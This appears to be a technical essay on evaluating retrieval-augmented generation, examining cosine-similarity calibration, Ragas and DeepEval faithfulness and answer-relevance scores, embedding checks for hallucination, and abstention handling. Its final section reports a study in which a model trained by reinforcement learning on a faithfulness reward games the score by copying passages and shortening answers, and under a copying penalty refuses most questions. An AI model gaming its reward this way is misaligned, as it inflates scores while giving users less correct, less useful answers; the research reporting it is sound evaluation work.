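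Embedding models differ widely in how similar they score random pairs of texts. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between such pairs for three models trained to compare texts. It was 0.02 for all-mpnet-base, 0.31 for BGE-large and 0.70 for E5-large. An answer relevance of 0.70 could therefore be a good result with all-mpnet-base and no better than chance with E5-large.

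Human ratings also show that a cosine cutoff that works for one embedding model does not carry over to another, even when both rank sentence pairs well. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six models with human similarity ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, on 1,379 sentence pairs. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, but a cosine cutoff of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of them with all-mpnet-base and 84.5% with gte-base. The six models ranked the pairs almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings.

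Another objection to cosine similarity is that its values can be arbitrary. Roychowdhury and colleagues cite Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), who made this argument in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* about simple linear models like those used to recommend films. Such a model predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying the user's embedding and the film's embedding number by number and adding up the products. Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 2) and (2, −1) and a user has (4, 1). The predictions are 6 and 7, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we double the first number of each film and halve the second, and do the reverse for the user, the films become (2, 1) and (4, −0.5) and the user becomes (2, 2). The predictions are still 6 and 7, but the cosine between the films is now 0.83. One common way of training these models does not favour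 either version, so it does not determine the cosine between two films.

Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models and said that they expected similar or worse trouble in deep ones. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) puts the point more generally: a linear transformation that can be undone keeps all the information in a set of embeddings but can change their cosines. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but replies that the freedom disappears if training forces every embedding to have length 1, as is usual for models that compare sentences. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help. (The proof overlooks some symmetrical arrangements that survive stretching, though a large collection of texts is unlikely to form one.)

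The reply seems right for most embedding models that a RAG developer would use, so arbitrary cosines probably didn't cause the problem at Ericsson. But a fixed value can still be on an unfamiliar scale. Tacheny compared models of the kind Bouhsine defends, and a cosine of 0.8 meant very different things from one model to another.

Tacheny also tested a remedy by fitting an increasing curve for each model to convert its cosines into human ratings. Before this calibration, 29% to 73% of the pairs that passed a cutoff of 0.8 were similar by the human ratings, depending on the model. Afterwards, 79% to 86% were. The calibration did not carry over to two other datasets, where people had rated relatedness under different instructions, although the models still agreed with one another. A developer who wanted a meaningful answer relevance score would thus need human ratings of pairs of questions,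 preferably from the same field as the application.

Without calibration, a developer can still compare two versions of a system if the embedding model and the judge stay fixed. The result may depend on the choice of embedding model, because Ragas averages the cosines, and two models that rank every pair in the same order can still rank the averages differently. Suppose version A scores 0.80 on both of two questions, while version B scores 0.95 and 0.60. A has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.775. If a second embedding model gives 0.55 in place of 0.80, 0.90 in place of 0.95, and 0.50 in place of 0.60, B has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.55.

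### A false date and a restated question

In an example from the Ragas documentation, the question is "When was the first super bowl?" and the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917. The example uses GPT-4o mini as the judge and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as the embedding model. The variations on this answer below show what affects the score. The 0.917 score comes from the documentation, but the regenerated questions are illustrations.

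| Answer | Likely regenerated question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The first Super Bowl was held on January 15, 1967 | When was the first Super Bowl held? | 0.917 in the documentation |
| The first Super Bowl was held on January 15, 1976 | When was the first Super Bowl held? | Unchanged |
| January 15, 1967 | What is the date? | Much lower |
| The first Super Bowl was held in Los Angeles | Where was the first Super Bowl held? | Somewhat lower |

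The second answer is wrong by nine years, but the questions regenerated from it can stay the same, as with a wrong year in the bridge answer. They leave the date out, so the embedding model never processes it. Even a model without the insensitivity to numbers that Deng and colleagues found in embeddings would therefore give the same score.

The third answer is correct but should score badly, just as a bare "May 2021" would in the bridge example. Instructing the generator to begin every answer by restating the question should therefore raise the average score without changing any facts or retrieved passages. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured effect. The drop in answer relevance with Ericsson's tuned generator would fit this inference if that model's answers were shorter.

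Restating the question can be useful, because a full sentence is easier to quote or check later than a bare date. But it doesn't affect whether the answer is based on evidence.

### Abstentions and the zero rule

Evasive replies can benefit from the same repetition. One of the replies that Roychowdhury and colleagues print begins "NO ANSWER FOUND" and goes on to name the very network operation that the question was about. Their version of the formula has no rule against such replies, so a judge could easily have rebuilt something close to the original question. High scores for refusals may be one reason why wrong passages cost so little. (Faithfulness had trouble with these replies too, and gave two of them opposite scores, 0 and 1.)

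In AutoRAG-Research's copy of the Ragas method, the later rule against noncommittal replies sets the score to 0 only if the judge flags every generation as noncommittal. A refusal with an average cosine of 0.95 therefore scores 0.95 if the judge flags two of three generations, and 0 if it flags all three.

The rule also rewards guessing. Suppose a council's notices answer 80 of 100 questions, and a system scores 0.90 on each of those and abstains on the other 20. Its average is 0.72. If the developer removes the option to abstain and the system invents 20 direct answers that also score 0.90, the average rises to 0.90. Scoring abstentions separately, by whether the documents lacked the answer, would avoid this.

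*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026), an entry to the LongEval shared task on answering scientific questions, shows answer relevance and grounding diverging with much newer models. For each question, the organizers supplied ten retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. The paper compared four systems on 47 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the Ragas judge. Two of the systems used Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on selected passages. One of these also dropped weak passages before writing and removed unsupported citations afterwards. The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, received all ten documents in full.

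In the table below, global faithfulness is the share of claims that at least one of the ten documents supports. Citation faithfulness is the share of claims supported by the documents that the answer cites.

| System | Answer relevance | Global faithfulness | Citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.646 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 0.531 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
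| Gemma with filter and citation check | 0.476 | 0.784 | 0.758 |

The systems rank in exactly the opposite order on citation faithfulness and answer relevance. The judge could best recover the question from GPT-5.5's answers, but it found support in the cited documents for well under half of their claims. The Gemma system with the filter came last on relevance. Michaels and Johnson attribute this partly to the metric penalizing the system for abstaining when the remaining passages lacked the evidence. If the two Gemma systems were otherwise equal, about five abstentions scored at 0 would account for the whole gap between them.

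The evidence is thin because it comes from 47 questions and a single judge that nobody had checked against human ratings. The filter's small gain in citation faithfulness over plain Gemma was not statistically significant. Michaels and Johnson conclude from the scores and their own reading of the outputs that the two stronger models wrote mostly from what they had learned in training. The judge may also have missed support spread across ten long documents.

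The organizers also used their hidden reference answers to count how many nuggets, or key facts that a good answer should contain, each system's answers covered. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 44%, GPT-5.5 31%, plain Gemma 21% and the filtered version 15%. Answer relevance ranked the systems in the same order, except that it swapped the top two. It was therefore a fairly good guide here for a developer who wanted fuller answers, but its top-ranked system was the worst of the four at giving answers that readers could check against the citations.

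## An experiment on embedding similarity as a check for hallucination

Answer relevance uses an embedding model to compare two questions. Some developers also use an embedding model to compare the answer with the retrieved documents, on the theory that an answer unlike any of them is probably made up. The comparison takes milliseconds and doesn't require an LLM judge.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested how many good answers an embedding-similarity check would reject if it had to catch nearly every hallucination. On one widely used benchmark, it rejected every good answer. Sinha posted the paper on 17 December 2025 and a revised version the next day, and the two differ on several figures that affect the conclusions.

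### Three scores and one threshold

The similarity score is one minus the highest cosine between the answer and any retrieved document:

d = 1 − max cos(answer, document)

If the haulier's answer has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the closest notice, d is 0.10. A high d suggests that the answer may be hallucinated. The revised version compares the answer with single sentences of the context instead of whole documents. Sinha averaged d with two other scores.

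| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 minus the highest cosine |
| Entailment | 1 minus the probability that the documents support the answer, as estimated by an entailment model |
| Token matching | Share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the documents |

An entailment model is a small classifier trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha used one called DeBERTa.

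None of these scores has a natural cutoff, so Sinha set one by a method called conformal prediction:

1. Collect several hundred answers already known to be hallucinated and compute the score of each.
2. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that about 5% of them fall below it. With 629 hallucinations, the number listed for HaluEval, that is the 31st lowest score.
3. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.
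4. Count how many faithful answers the check also flags. This share, the false alarm rate, is the measure of failure.

The method guarantees a catch rate of about 95% as long as new hallucinations resemble the ones used for calibration, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on the rate of false alarms.

On HaluEval, a benchmark of right and wrong answers, the threshold was 0.060. Hallucinated answers had a mean score of 0.332 and faithful ones 0.302, so even a faithful answer with an average score was five times over the threshold and was flagged. A threshold between the two means, such as 0.317, would presumably have cleared many faithful answers, but would have missed far more than 5% of the hallucinations. The threshold was so low because of the few hallucinations that were most similar to their documents.

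### The false alarm rates

| Dataset | Where the hallucinated answers came from | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in answers from other documents | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 wrote biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several models answered from supplied texts | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers | 100% |

The perfect result on Natural Questions is expected, because embedding similarity measures topic and a swapped answer is usually on a different topic from the retrieved text. For example, a swapped answer about the ferry timetable is easy to spot among notices about a bridge.

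The baseline for the other rows is a check that flags 95% of all answers at random, which would have a false alarm rate of 95%. The scores did no better than that on HaluEval. The RAGTruth figure comes from only 65 faithful answers, of which the check flagged 57, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 94.5%. That is probably better than random flagging, but not by enough to be useful. The WikiBio figure is also imprecise, because 92% of that dataset is hallucinated and few faithful answers remain to test. The printed means don't support Sinha's claim that the pattern of scores reverses between WikiBio and HaluEval, since hallucinated HaluEval answers still scored slightly higher than faithful ones, as the method requires.

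Sinha then gave 200 HaluEval examples to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to label each answer "faithful" or "hallucination". The model's false alarm rate was 7%, and Sinha concluded that the task can be solved by reasoning, even though embeddings don't capture the difference between the two kinds of answer.

Comparing the false alarm rates of 7% and 100% isn't fair, because the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations. When Sinha relaxed the embedding check to the same catch rate, its false alarm rate fell to about 78%. That is still far worse than the judge on this data, and worse than the 67% that random flagging would have given. The judge's false alarm rate at a 95% catch rate is unknown, since a one-word verdict has no threshold to adjust. The 78% also contradicts the paper's statement that false alarms on real hallucinations stay above 90% at every setting.

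The revised version omits the 67% catch rate and lists the judge's 7% in a column for false alarms at a 95% catch rate. It also reports an F1 of 0.91 for the judge. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, with recall, which is the catch rate. A judge that caught 67% with 7% false alarms on an evenly split set would have an F1 of about 0.77. It would need to catch about 90%, with the same false-alarm rate, to reach 0.91.

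### Whether HaluEval's errors are real

Sinha calls the HaluEval errors "real" and the swapped answers "synthetic", but "real" doesn't fit because ChatGPT was told to produce the HaluEval errors. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer (taken from HotpotQA, an existing question set) and a supporting passage, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". They did this with two styles of instruction, then had ChatGPT choose the more convincing result.

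In their example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road, in Kentucky, and is also known as Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60", and the model's hallucinated answer is "U.S. Highway 70". This error substitutes one name for another, and Sinha elsewhere lists entity substitution among the synthetic errors that make a detector look better than it is.

HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary, hand-labelled ChatGPT replies, of which 977 include a hallucination. But these replies answer general requests with no passage attached, so they can't be used to test a check that compares answers with documents.

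The second step of the procedure matters most for a similarity score, because ChatGPT picked the wrong answer closest to the right one, which tends to leave answers that differ by a number or a name. A RAG system that adds an invented cost to a good answer about a bridge makes a different kind of mistake. HaluEval is a hard test for embeddings partly because of this filtering, so the 100% should not be read as the rate a developer would see in use.

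The same data is easy for other detectors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, class HaluEval's errors as prompted rather than naturally occurring. A classifier they fine-tuned reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66 to 69% on benchmarks of natural errors. Prompted answers presumably have regularities of length or style that a classifier can learn but cosine similarity can't detect. The result also shows that the texts in HaluEval's two classes are almost perfectly separable, which undercuts a claim in Sinha's revised version. Sinha inferred from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings that no boundary of any shape could separate the classes without a catastrophic number of false alarms. That may still hold for the particular embeddings in the plot.

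*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the better test because models wrote its nearly 18,000 answers in the normal course of a RAG task, and annotators marked the unsupported words by hand. Sinha's case against similarity as a safety check therefore rests mainly on those 57 false alarms out of 65.

### Whether better-trained models make the check worse

Sinha attributes the failures to training chat models on human preferences, arguing that people prefer answers that sound plausible, so the errors that remain are the most convincing ones. The false alarm rates seem to fit this explanation, at 50% for GPT-3 and 100% for the later ChatGPT. But the two datasets also differ in task, answer length and how the errors arose. Sinha didn't run a direct test, which would compare answers from the same model before and after preference training, using the same questions and documents.

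Within RAGTruth, where the models did the same tasks, the rates were 89% for OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral. With 65 faithful answers in total, the sample is too small to distinguish these rates.

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, comes closer to testing this, using 5,767 answers by six models to the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Shen's method links a sentence of the answer to a passage if their cosine similarity is at least 0.4, and gives a high score to answers whose sentences have many links. Grounded answers should score higher than hallucinated ones. They did for three sizes of Llama 2, but the hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B.

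Shen interprets this as two styles of hallucination, with the Llama models departing from the passages and the GPT models staying close to their wording while adding something unsupported. This account is plausible and would support Sinha, but the evidence is fragile because the reversal depends on the cutoff. At 0.5, the reversal remains only for GPT-4, and at 0.6 and 0.7, grounded answers score higher for all six models.

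| Cosine cutoff | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.029 | −0.010 | −0.008 | −0.038 |
| 0.5 | +0.074 | +0.025 | +0.048 | −0.023 |
| 0.6 | +0.092 | +0.094 | +0.102 | +0.019 |
| 0.7 | +0.115 | +0.113 | +0.085 | +0.060 |

The figures are the mean score of grounded answers minus that of hallucinated ones, so a negative number means the hallucinated answers scored higher on average. GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its answers. If that rate holds in the test portion of 146 answers, its row of results depends on about six hallucinations.

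Shen's data shows fairly clearly that similarity is a weak check for hallucination for all of these models. The best single measure, the share of sentences with at least one linked passage, reached an AUROC of only 0.589 over the whole test set.

### Entailment is not the same as similarity

Sinha groups cosine similarity and entailment together as "semantic" methods that fail in the same way. The first version of the paper contains a counterexample, an entailment-based ensemble with a false alarm rate of 57%, which is still too high for most uses but well below 100%.

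The revised version drops this result and lists a false alarm rate of 100% for every score except the LLM judge's. It also reports AUROCs on HaluEval, which again differ between scores, at 0.65 for token matching, 0.72 for similarity and 0.81 for entailment. Sinha explains how an AUROC of 0.81 can go with a false alarm rate of 100%. The entailment model gave faithful answers an average support probability of 0.933 and hallucinated ones 0.415, but the scores for hallucinated answers were split between values near 0 and near 1. To catch 95% of the hallucinations, the check had to flag every answer scoring below about 0.999, including virtually all the faithful ones.

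So the entailment model confidently rejected many of the hallucinations and confidently accepted the rest. For a rough estimate of how it would compare with the judge at a less demanding setting, suppose every probability were exactly 0 or 1. Those averages would then mean that the model rejected just under 60% of the hallucinated answers and 7% of the faithful ones. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rejected 67% and 7%. The real probabilities were not all 0 or 1, but the estimate suggests that much of the contrast between "semantics" and "reasoning" comes from requiring a 95% catch rate of the entailment model and not of the judge.

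Whether 95% is the right requirement depends on the use. A hospital that wants to block unsupported statements about doses may well need it, and Sinha is right that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee it, but a developer deciding which answers to read first doesn't need it.

### Similarity against trained verifiers

Several papers from 2026 compare scores that take little compute with purpose-built hallucination detectors. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.41 for cosine similarity on 5,000 test items, slightly worse than guessing. Word overlap scored 0.42, and a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, scored 0.86.

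*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) compares the cosine similarity between source and answer embeddings with the paper's own system, HallDetect. HallDetect splits an answer into claims, checks each against passages of several lengths with an entailment model, and flags the whole answer if the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. On summaries of dialogue, cosine similarity had an F1 of 0.282, while HallDetect had 0.333 to 0.362, depending on the language model that extracted the claims. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, cosine similarity scored 0.603, which was higher than one of HallDetect's three scores (0.455, 0.632 and 0.672).

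Oukelmoun and colleagues suggest that the embedding model's biomedical training helped it recognize plausible statements. Their cutoff may also have happened to suit the model. They flagged any answer with a cosine below 0.5, but the same cosine indicates different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. On PubMedQA, the check caught 92% of the hallucinations, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Each result also comes from a single run.

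Trained verifiers have performed much better on RAGTruth. *SIRIN* (2026) compares a small language model trained on labelled examples with GPT-5.4-mini, a newer general model without that training. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) runs an entailment model, the fact-checking model MiniCheck and an LLM judge on the same sentences. *RAGognizer* (2026) covers MiniCheck, Vectara's HHEM and LettuceDetect, a detector trained on RAGTruth.

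| Source | Detector | What it graded | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Best similarity measure | Whole answers to questions | 0.589 |
| Bouke | Entailment, passage by passage | Sentences, all tasks | 0.721 |
| Bouke | MiniCheck, full context | Sentences, all tasks | 0.831 |
| Bouke | LLM judge with 14 billion parameters | Sentences, all tasks | 0.853 |
| *RAGognizer* | MiniCheck-7B | Whole answers to questions | 0.631 |
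| *RAGognizer* | HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole answers to questions | 0.717 |
| *RAGognizer* | LettuceDetect | Whole answers to questions | 0.919 |
| *SIRIN* | GPT-5.4-mini | Three tasks separately | 0.820 to 0.888 |
| *SIRIN* | Trained Qwen3-4B | Three tasks separately | 0.918 to 0.935 |

Rows from different papers aren't strictly comparable. MiniCheck scores 0.831 in one paper and 0.631 in another, but the two used different model versions, tasks and units of text. The two highest results come from detectors trained on labelled examples, which a developer with a new collection of documents won't have. In Bouke's test on RAGBench, a set of mostly short answers, MiniCheck fell to 0.647 and the LLM judge to 0.714. Still, every verifier in the table scores higher than the similarity measure, most by a wide margin.

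HaluEval also looks less forbidding here. MiniCheck-7B scored 0.814 on its questions and HHEM 0.770, in both cases higher than on RAGTruth.

In the revised paper, Sinha offers developers a choice between fast, unreliable embedding checks and slow, safe LLM judges, and calls the judges' extra cost a "safety tax" of 30 times. Bouke's figures include an option between these two, full-context MiniCheck. Its AUROC was within 0.022 of the 14-billion-parameter judge's, and it needed about 717 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, roughly a twenty-eighth of the judge's total of about 20,400 billion.

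The LLM judge's extra cost over the embedding ensemble is doubtful. Sinha's first version gives the cost of judging 200 answers as about $0.02, or $0.10 per thousand. The revised version gives $15 per thousand for the same model, and its main cost table lists the ensemble at $0.10 per thousand. At the first version's price, the judge would cost no more than the ensemble, though it would still be slower, at 1.8 seconds per answer compared with 12 milliseconds.

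### Numbers, negations and borrowed words

The highway example shows why a wrong answer can still have an embedding close to that of its source. "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" have the same topic, form and length, and differ only in a number, which embeddings represent poorly. In the number test by Deng and colleagues, five encoder models, the older and smaller type that includes Sinha's BGE-base, chose correctly 51% of the time on average, compared with 56% for models built from large language models. MiniLM-L6, the model Shen used, scored 50.6% on whole numbers up to 999.

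The best result for any model and number format was 74%, for NV-Embed-v2 on decimals such as 0.8. The same model fell to 49% on four-digit whole numbers. A larger embedding model might therefore reduce the problem for some kinds of figure, but it would not help with a wrong year. Sinha's first version also reports that the failure persisted with OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large.

The usual tests of embedding models do little to expose the problem with negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that seven of the eight task types in MTEB, a standard test suite, use embedding similarity, and that the usual definition of similarity leaves out negation. Kersting and colleagues note that the problem is greatest when a small but important change occurs within a larger block of text. RAG answers often contain errors of this kind, such as one wrong "not" or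 one invented sum in an otherwise sound paragraph.

Sinha's token-matching score can help with some of these errors because it compares words directly. The passage about Zilpo Road contains "U.S.", "Highway" and "60" but not "70", so the false answer has one unmatched token in three and the right answer has none. But the passage also mentions Interstate 64, and if the model had given that as its answer, every word would have matched and the answer would still have been wrong. A literal match also doesn't show that the words are in the right relation to each other, and a model that answers from a passage can combine the passage's words into a false statement.

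Shen describes a case in which GPT-4 was asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys. The answer included a step that no passage supported, but its phrasing followed the passages so closely that it received the highest possible score, 1.00. By contrast, a Llama 2 answer about a Samsung phone message mentioned a SIM card, which the passages never did, and received the lowest score, −0.33.

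A similarity check can catch errors like the SIM card answer with little computation, and Sinha proposes using one as a first filter, with an LLM judge reserved for uncertain cases. But if the filter treats answers as certain because they resemble the documents, the keyboard answer will never reach the judge. A developer could safely reject or recheck an answer with low similarity, but would need some other check before accepting one with high similarity.

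## High faithfulness scores with no documents retrieved

An LLM judge can check an answer claim by claim and still give it a high score when no evidence supports it. The score depends largely on how the metric treats claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. DeepEval, another open-source evaluation library, counts such claims in the answer's favour by default. In a biomedical test, its faithfulness score was highest when the system retrieved no documents.

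### The biomedical comparison

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) compared five ways of searching 40,181 passages from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They tested each method on the same 250 questions, drawn at random from a subset of the biomedical benchmark BioASQ. Each search returned ten passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer and was also the judge, a circularity that Bal and Puhan acknowledge. In a sixth condition, the model received the questions without any passages.

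| Search method | Context precision | Context recall | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Embeddings and keywords | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Embeddings, then reranking by a second model | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.701 |
| Several rewordings of the question | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.897 | 0.680 |
| Selection for variety | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.893 | 0.658 |
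| No passages | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The last row's 95% confidence interval for faithfulness runs from 0.965 to 0.990, and no search method's interval goes above 0.922, so the last row's lead is not noise. A developer who looked only at faithfulness would therefore turn search off.

Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 an artefact, because a model that receives no passages has nothing to contradict. The other five rows are affected too, because each extra passage adds facts that a claim might contradict, which can lower a given answer's score but never raise it. Bal and Puhan also take the narrow range from 0.893 to 0.902 as a sign that their prompt, which told the model to use only what it was given, suppressed hallucination whichever search method supplied the passages. The prompt may have done so, but this score is poor evidence for it, because an invented claim lowers the score only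 if a passage happens to contradict it.

Abstentions may also have contributed. The prompt told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents did not contain enough information, which is the right reply to every question when there are no documents. Bal and Puhan describe the no-passage answers as generic biomedical text that misses the question, but they do not report how many were abstentions. If many were, the answer relevance score of 0.287 is low partly because the model followed its instructions.

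The judge also seems to have departed from the definition. With no retrieved documents to contradict, every answer should have scored exactly 1, but the average was 0.022 lower, equivalent to five or six of the 250 answers scoring 0.

### Support or absence of contradiction

DeepEval's *Faithfulness* page gives the same ratio as Ragas but accepts any claim that does not contradict a fact in the context, whereas Ragas requires the context to support the claim. The definitions differ only on claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts, such as the £2 million repair cost in the bridge example.

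DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent on this point. Its FAQ states that the metric rewards only claims the context supports, but that is true only if the developer turns on the penalize_ambiguous_claims option, which is off by default.

*Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by the pseudonymous developer eyanpen, describes a system that gave a detailed technical answer about mobile networks when the retrieved context was little more than a table of contents. The judge extracted 20 claims and marked every one "idk", meaning that the context could neither confirm nor refute it. The score was 20/20 = 1.00, but with the option on it would have been 0/20 = 0. The option can also penalize reasonable claims, because eyanpen's judge marked a fair summary of well-documented details as "idk".

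DeepEval now offers another mode in which a model called Jev grades the whole answer. Half the score depends on whether the context supports every claim, a quarter on whether it contradicts none, and a quarter on how much of the answer is grounded. If Jev judged correctly and decisively, the mobile network answer would score about 0.25.

The table below applies the two basic definitions to five invented replies to the haulier's question about when Alder Bridge reopened to lorries. The search returns either both the notice ("Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2021") and the ferry passage ("The ferry timetable changes in June"), or only the ferry passage.

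| Reply | Support, both passages | No contradiction, both passages | Support, ferry only | No contradiction, ferry only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The bridge repairs cost £2 million | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| I don't have that information | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The ferry timetable changes in June | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

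These scores assume that the judge follows the definition and treats the abstention as one claim. If the judge extracts no claims, both formulas give 0/0, and the result depends on how the software handles that case.

The last column shows the biomedical result on a small scale. Every reply gets a perfect score, and the false date's score rises from 0 to 1 only because the search missed the notice. The support definition catches the invented cost and the false date in both cases. But it also gives the copied ferry sentence a 1, although that sentence is useless to the haulier. And when the search finds only the ferry passage, the abstention is the best of the five replies but scores 0, the same as an invented date.

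Human ratings also seem to favour the support definition. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, ran both libraries with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On 172 news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the source article, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.676 for Ragas and 0.395 for DeepEval. On 198 dialogue replies, the correlations were only 0.171 for Ragas and −0.052 for DeepEval. However, it is unclear which rule this comparison tested, because Meshkov describes DeepEval's verdicts as "fully", "partially" and "not", which matches neither the library's documentation nor eyanpen's account.

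### Questions that the documents only partly cover

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot in which the abstention problem appears. Each question had three parts, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, but the material covers only the degree and the test. A good reply answers those two parts and declines to answer the third. Mohammadi wrote five such questions with six sets of material each, and ran each of the 30 cases five times on each of two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

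When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude made unsupported claims for 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and admit any gaps cut these rates to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Most of the remaining errors overstated what the material did cover. For instance, the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, but an answer gave 6.5 as the score needed, without the "most".

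Mohammadi then tested Ragas faithfulness on twenty responses from earlier runs, fifteen of which had been labelled by hand as containing at least one unsupported claim. Ragas, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its judge, scored all twenty below 1. Treating any score below 1 as a warning therefore matched the hand labels on 15 responses, the same as flagging every response without reading it, and gave a Cohen's kappa of 0. No other cutoff separated the five responses without unsupported claims from the rest.

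The pilot's own judge agreed with the labels on 19 of the 20 responses. Its prompt defined withholding as acceptable, whether or not the reply mentioned the gap. Its task was easier here than in the rest of the study, where it judged each part separately. Across the two labelling rounds that supplied these responses, it matched Mohammadi's labels on 28 of 30 parts in the first round and 18 of 30 in the second, which added a category for extra claims. Mohammadi assigned all the labels and also wrote the judge's instructions.

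Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The abstention fails by definition, since reference material can't confirm what an assistant knows. The arithmetic should arguably have passed, because a reader can infer a sum from its parts. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from an overly strict judge. Mohammadi does not consider this a flaw in Ragas, which measures whether a response stays within its context, but concludes that the score is unsuitable when an assistant should withhold an answer.

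A different judge could also change which model scored higher. Without the added instruction, Claude handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 44% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the figures were 30% for Claude and 32% for Llama.

*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, keeps the Ragas faithfulness judge but handles abstentions first. A separate judge, more than 97% accurate, identifies replies that amount to "I don't know".

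| | The system answers, at least in part | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain at least part of the answer | Ragas faithfulness | 0 |
| The documents do not contain the answer | 0 | 1 |

Under this rule, the haulier's abstention would score 1 when the search finds only the ferry passage, provided the answerability label refers to what the search returned. Ragas would still grade mixed replies like those Mohammadi tested, which answer two parts of a question and withhold the third. Someone must also label each question as answerable or not, so the combined score is no longer reference-free.

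### Copying from the passages

A sentence copied word for word from the context is almost certain to count as supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much this helps a score. They treated a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fell within verbatim runs of five or more words from the passages. By the human labels in RAGTruth, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the models had written themselves. A faithfulness score R based on the share of supported sentences is then:

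R = s_w + c × (s_c − s_w)

Here c is the share of sentences that are copied, s_c is the support rate of copied sentences, and s_w is the support rate of sentences the model writes itself. With the RAGTruth figures, R is 0.878 for an answer with no copying, about 0.93 if half the sentences are copied, and 0.981 if all are. The increase comes entirely from copying, since s_w stays at 0.878.

Pham and colleagues then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train models with this score as the reward. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. Exact match measures correctness against reference answers. All figures are percentages except the word counts.

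| Training | Faithfulness | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Training raised faithfulness and lowered correctness in every version of the model. With the plain reward, the model wrote very short answers and copied most of the words. Adding a penalty for copying stopped that, but the model then declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

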